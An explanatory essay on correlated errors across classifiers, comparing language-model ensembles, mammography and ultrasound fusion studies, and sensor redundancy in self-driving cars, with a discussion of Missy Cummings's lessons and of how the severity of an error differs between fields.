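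Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that pairwise correlation can also understate how often a whole group of models fails. Suppose three models each miss two of four questions, and any two of them have exactly one miss in common. The errors of every pair then have a correlation of zero, but all three models may miss the same question, or there may be no question that all three miss.

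Chen gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the size of the gap is uncertain. No method that picks one of the models' answers could be right on those 17. Likewise, in a car with three sensors, a low ρ for each pair doesn't establish that camera, lidar and radar rarely fail together.

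Choosing models from different families is a common precaution against shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it by having 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true. They read the verdicts with probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly.

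The joint-failure formula shows how this can happen. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the more varied pair is slightly less accurate, and each model accepts 22%, the joint rate rises to 9.3%, which cancels most of the benefit of diversity.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that accept the same pair must share an error. The method can't detect a shared error in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

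Diversity helps a little when developers select for it directly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well their responses to the same prompts compress together. Texts with a similar structure compress better as a pair. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, the groups whose members differed most on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar accuracy.

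### Two kinds of image of the same breast

Very different classifiers can make many of the same errors. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* covers 454 women treated for breast cancer who later developed cancer in the other breast. A neural network and human radiologists read the same mammograms. The network missed 183 of the cancers and the radiologists missed 211. If their errors were independent, they would both have missed about 85 cancers. They both missed 145, which corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 0.54 between their errors.

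Doctors used other means, including ultrasound, magnetic resonance imaging and physical examination, to find the 211 cancers that the radiologists missed. This shows that other kinds of examination can supply information that a mammogram lacks. The study can't show how often they do, because it leaves out any cancers that every method missed.

Mammography and ultrasound miss cancers for different physical reasons. On a mammogram, dense breast tissue and tumours both look white, so the tissue can hide a tumour. Ultrasound forms its image from echoes of sound and works much better in dense tissue, but it doesn't show the tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. In 240 women with dense breasts, ultrasound detected 85.3% of cancers and mammography 61.8%, according to *Comparison of Diagnostic Accuracy of Ultrasound and Mammography in Detecting Breast Cancer*.

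*Optimizing breast lesions diagnosis and decision-making with a deep learning fusion model* (2025) tests whether a neural network benefits from having both mammograms and ultrasound images. The researchers developed three networks with data from 1,126 women at one medical centre, giving one network mammograms, another ultrasound images and the third both. They then tested all three on 157 women from another centre, 78 with cancer and 79 with benign lesions.

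Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a test flags, and specificity is the share of benign lesions that it clears. The network that used both images had a sensitivity of 96.2%, compared with 83.3% for mammography alone, so it missed three cancers instead of 13. Its specificity was 66.7%, compared with 52.6% for ultrasound alone, so it raised about 26 false alarms instead of 37. It wasn't significantly better than ultrasound at finding cancers, or than mammography at clearing benign lesions. In effect, it combined the sensitivity of ultrasound with the specificity of mammography. The either-of-two rule would also have found more cancers, but with more false alarms.

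With so few patients, the results are less precise than they look. The paper gives a 95% interval of 94.5% to 97.8% for the combined network's sensitivity, but three misses among 78 cancers are consistent with a sensitivity anywhere from about 89% to 99%.

The study also included only lesions visible on both kinds of image, and radiologists cropped the images around them. It therefore tests whether a second kind of image helps classify a lesion that someone has already found, and it excludes cancers that one method missed completely. A comparable driving test would use only objects that both the camera and the lidar had detected.

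Radiologists who used the combined network raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer cancers. Working alone, a junior ultrasound reader recommended 104 biopsies, 34 of them for benign lesions, and missed eight cancers. With the network's help, the same reader recommended 86 biopsies, 12 of them for benign lesions, and missed four cancers (*Optimizing breast lesions diagnosis and decision-making with a deep learning fusion model*). The reader and the network each had more than 12 false alarms alone, so their false alarms must have overlapped only partly. The second reading took place two months after the first, so the reader is unlikely to have simply remembered the cases.

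A second image helps only if the software uses it well. *Multimodal deep learning for breast tumor classification* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined mammograms and ultrasound images from 663 women and tested the resulting model on 66 of them.

| Input and software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 65.1% | 62.6% |
| Ultrasound | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Both, full design | 82.0% | 79.3% |
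| Both, without attention modules | 34.5% | 87.5% |

The attention modules help each network give more weight to the informative parts of its images. Without them, the combined system found only about half as many cancers as either single-image network. It was also worse overall at separating cancers from benign lesions, so changing the alarm threshold wouldn't have fixed the problem. Fused object detectors that rely on lidar similarly fail to use good camera data. The test set contained only about 28 cancers, so chance could explain small differences in the table, but not a drop from 82.0% to 34.5%.

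Two other studies avoid training one network on all the data. Diagnostic Imaging's *Can multimodal AI improve cancer detection in dense breasts* describes combining two existing AI systems, one for mammograms and one for three-dimensional ultrasound, and testing the combination on 430 women. This approach is similar to the separate-channel design in cars. According to AuntMinnie's *Combined AI system on par with radiologists for detecting breast cancer*, the combination had higher specificity than either system alone and about the same sensitivity.

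*A Density-Informed Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Framework for Improving Breast Cancer Detection* (2025) describes software that chooses between mammography and thermal imaging based on breast density. The mammogram AI found 96% of cancers in fatty breasts but only 68% in dense ones. The percentages are consistent with 55 cancers among the study's 324 women. If that count is right, choosing by density reduced missed cancers from 10 to three and increased false alarms from 37 to 54.

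### Cummings's lessons from self-driving cars

In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023), Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argued that failures of self-driving cars hold lessons for other AI because the cars and language models work on the same principles. Both learn statistical patterns from examples and use them to guess what comes next, whether a word or a steering command.

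She draws five lessons. Automation replaces drivers' errors with programmers' errors. AI failures are hard to predict. Estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement when information is missing. Models need maintenance as the world changes. And one system's failure can affect everything around it, as when stopped robotaxis block a street.

Her best example of the value of extra sensors is a crash in March 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise said its model had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and discarded lidar data that showed the true position. The combined breast classifier without attention modules is a medical parallel, since it also had useful data from a second source and did worse than a system without that data.

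Language models, like programmers, can make the same errors as one another. Recruiters at different companies have different bad habits, but the companies may all buy similar software. Kim and colleagues simulated companies that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 companies ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. This isn't an error rate, because some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, but a suitable applicant whom every model wrongly ranks below the top quarter would get no interview at any company.

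Her claim that failures don't follow a predictable path is too strong for both cases. Doctors know that mammography misses more cancers in dense breasts, so they can order an ultrasound. It may be hard to predict which question a language model will get wrong, but once one model has failed, another's wrong answer is often easy to guess.

Her view that language models have no real knowledge dates from 2023, and the models have improved greatly since then. A narrower version still has support. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so treating their unanimity as near-certainty would have been badly overconfident. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed.

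Cummings's argument is strongest for lessons about software, testing and oversight, which depend on features that all these systems share. Findings about sensors need a stricter test before they are applied to other systems, because adding a second language model isn't equivalent to adding a radar, even though language models and perception systems both learn from examples.

### When the driving evidence carries over

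The case for a second sensor rests on four conditions, and other classifiers meet them to different degrees.

| Condition | Camera and radar | Mammography and ultrasound | Several language models, one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second input carries new information | Yes | Yes | No |
| Its failures have different triggers | Mostly | Mostly | Only partly |
| Labels and software don't bring back the same error | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Often not met |
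| Disagreement leads to a safe action | Slowing down, if there is time | More imaging or a biopsy | Only if someone has planned one |

A language model can get new information from outside the text, for example by looking up the statute that applies to a legal question or running a program to see whether it works. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources like these, since consensus doesn't provide it. But if several models consult the same document, they again share one input, and a mistake in the document can mislead all of them.

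Adding a second input that provides new information may not prevent shared errors if the same conditions make both inputs unreliable, as fog does for camera and lidar. A very small tumour might also be hard to recognise on both a mammogram and an ultrasound image. Test results should therefore include the overall average for joint misses and separate figures for the conditions most likely to cause them, such as small tumours or dense tissue.

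Training labels can undo the benefit of a second input. If developers label every lump by asking radiologists to look at its mammogram, a cancer that the mammogram hides is labelled benign, and the ultrasound network learns to call it benign too. The 2025 fusion study avoided this by basing its labels on laboratory examination of tissue. However, its training penalised the mammography and ultrasound branches for giving different predictions, which may have improved the combined answer but discourages the disagreements that could warn a doctor that one image is misleading. Gottschalk and colleagues did the opposite when they penalised their digit and letter classifiers for making the same errors.

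Disagreement prevents harm only if it leads to a useful response. A car may have a second or two to respond, whereas doctors usually have days and can order another scan. Their cautious response still has a downside. In the fusion study, 603 lesions fell into different risk groups on the two kinds of image, and 392 of these led to an unnecessary biopsy. A language model that answers questions can decline to answer or pass the question to a person. One that sends payments or changes files needs a rule that stops it before it acts, because a warning afterwards may be too late.

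### Why severity carries over less well

The joint-failure formula applies equally to detecting pedestrians, detecting tumours and answering exam questions. Harm has no comparable formula because it depends on what happens after the error.

The harm from a car's error depends largely on speed, while the harm from a missed cancer depends on how fast the tumour grows, when the next examination takes place and whether treatment still works by then. Sensitivity counts a missed slow-growing tumour the same as a missed aggressive one, just as mAP counts a distant parked car the same as one straight ahead.

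False alarms also differ in how much harm they do. Most drivers whose Teslas braked for shadows lost a little speed, while a woman with a false alarm may have a needle biopsy and weeks of worry. The balance between false alarms and missed cases also depends on how common the disease is. In the thermal imaging study, about one woman in six had cancer, and choosing by density produced 17 extra false alarms for seven extra cancers found. If doctors used the same system to screen 10,000 women, of whom 50 had cancer, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would find about six more cancers than mammography alone and raise about 630 more false alarms. Total errors would rise sharply, but whether total harm rose or fell would depend on how doctors followed up the alarms and how much earlier treatment helped those six women.

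The severity of a language model's error depends almost entirely on how people use the answer. A wrong answer about a drug dose is harmless in a quiz and dangerous in a hospital, but benchmarks score it the same either way. Cummings's contrast between a language model that produces nonsense and a car that can kill therefore doesn't always hold. A car's error affects the people near that car, whereas a misconception shared by several popular models can affect thousands of people on the same day, most of them slightly and a few badly.

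Even among cars, GM's radar versions seemed to have slightly fewer crashes than its camera versions, but the remaining crashes were no less severe. A hospital that adds ultrasound to its classifier can reasonably hope to miss fewer cancers, but it would have to follow patients for years to find out whether fewer women die.
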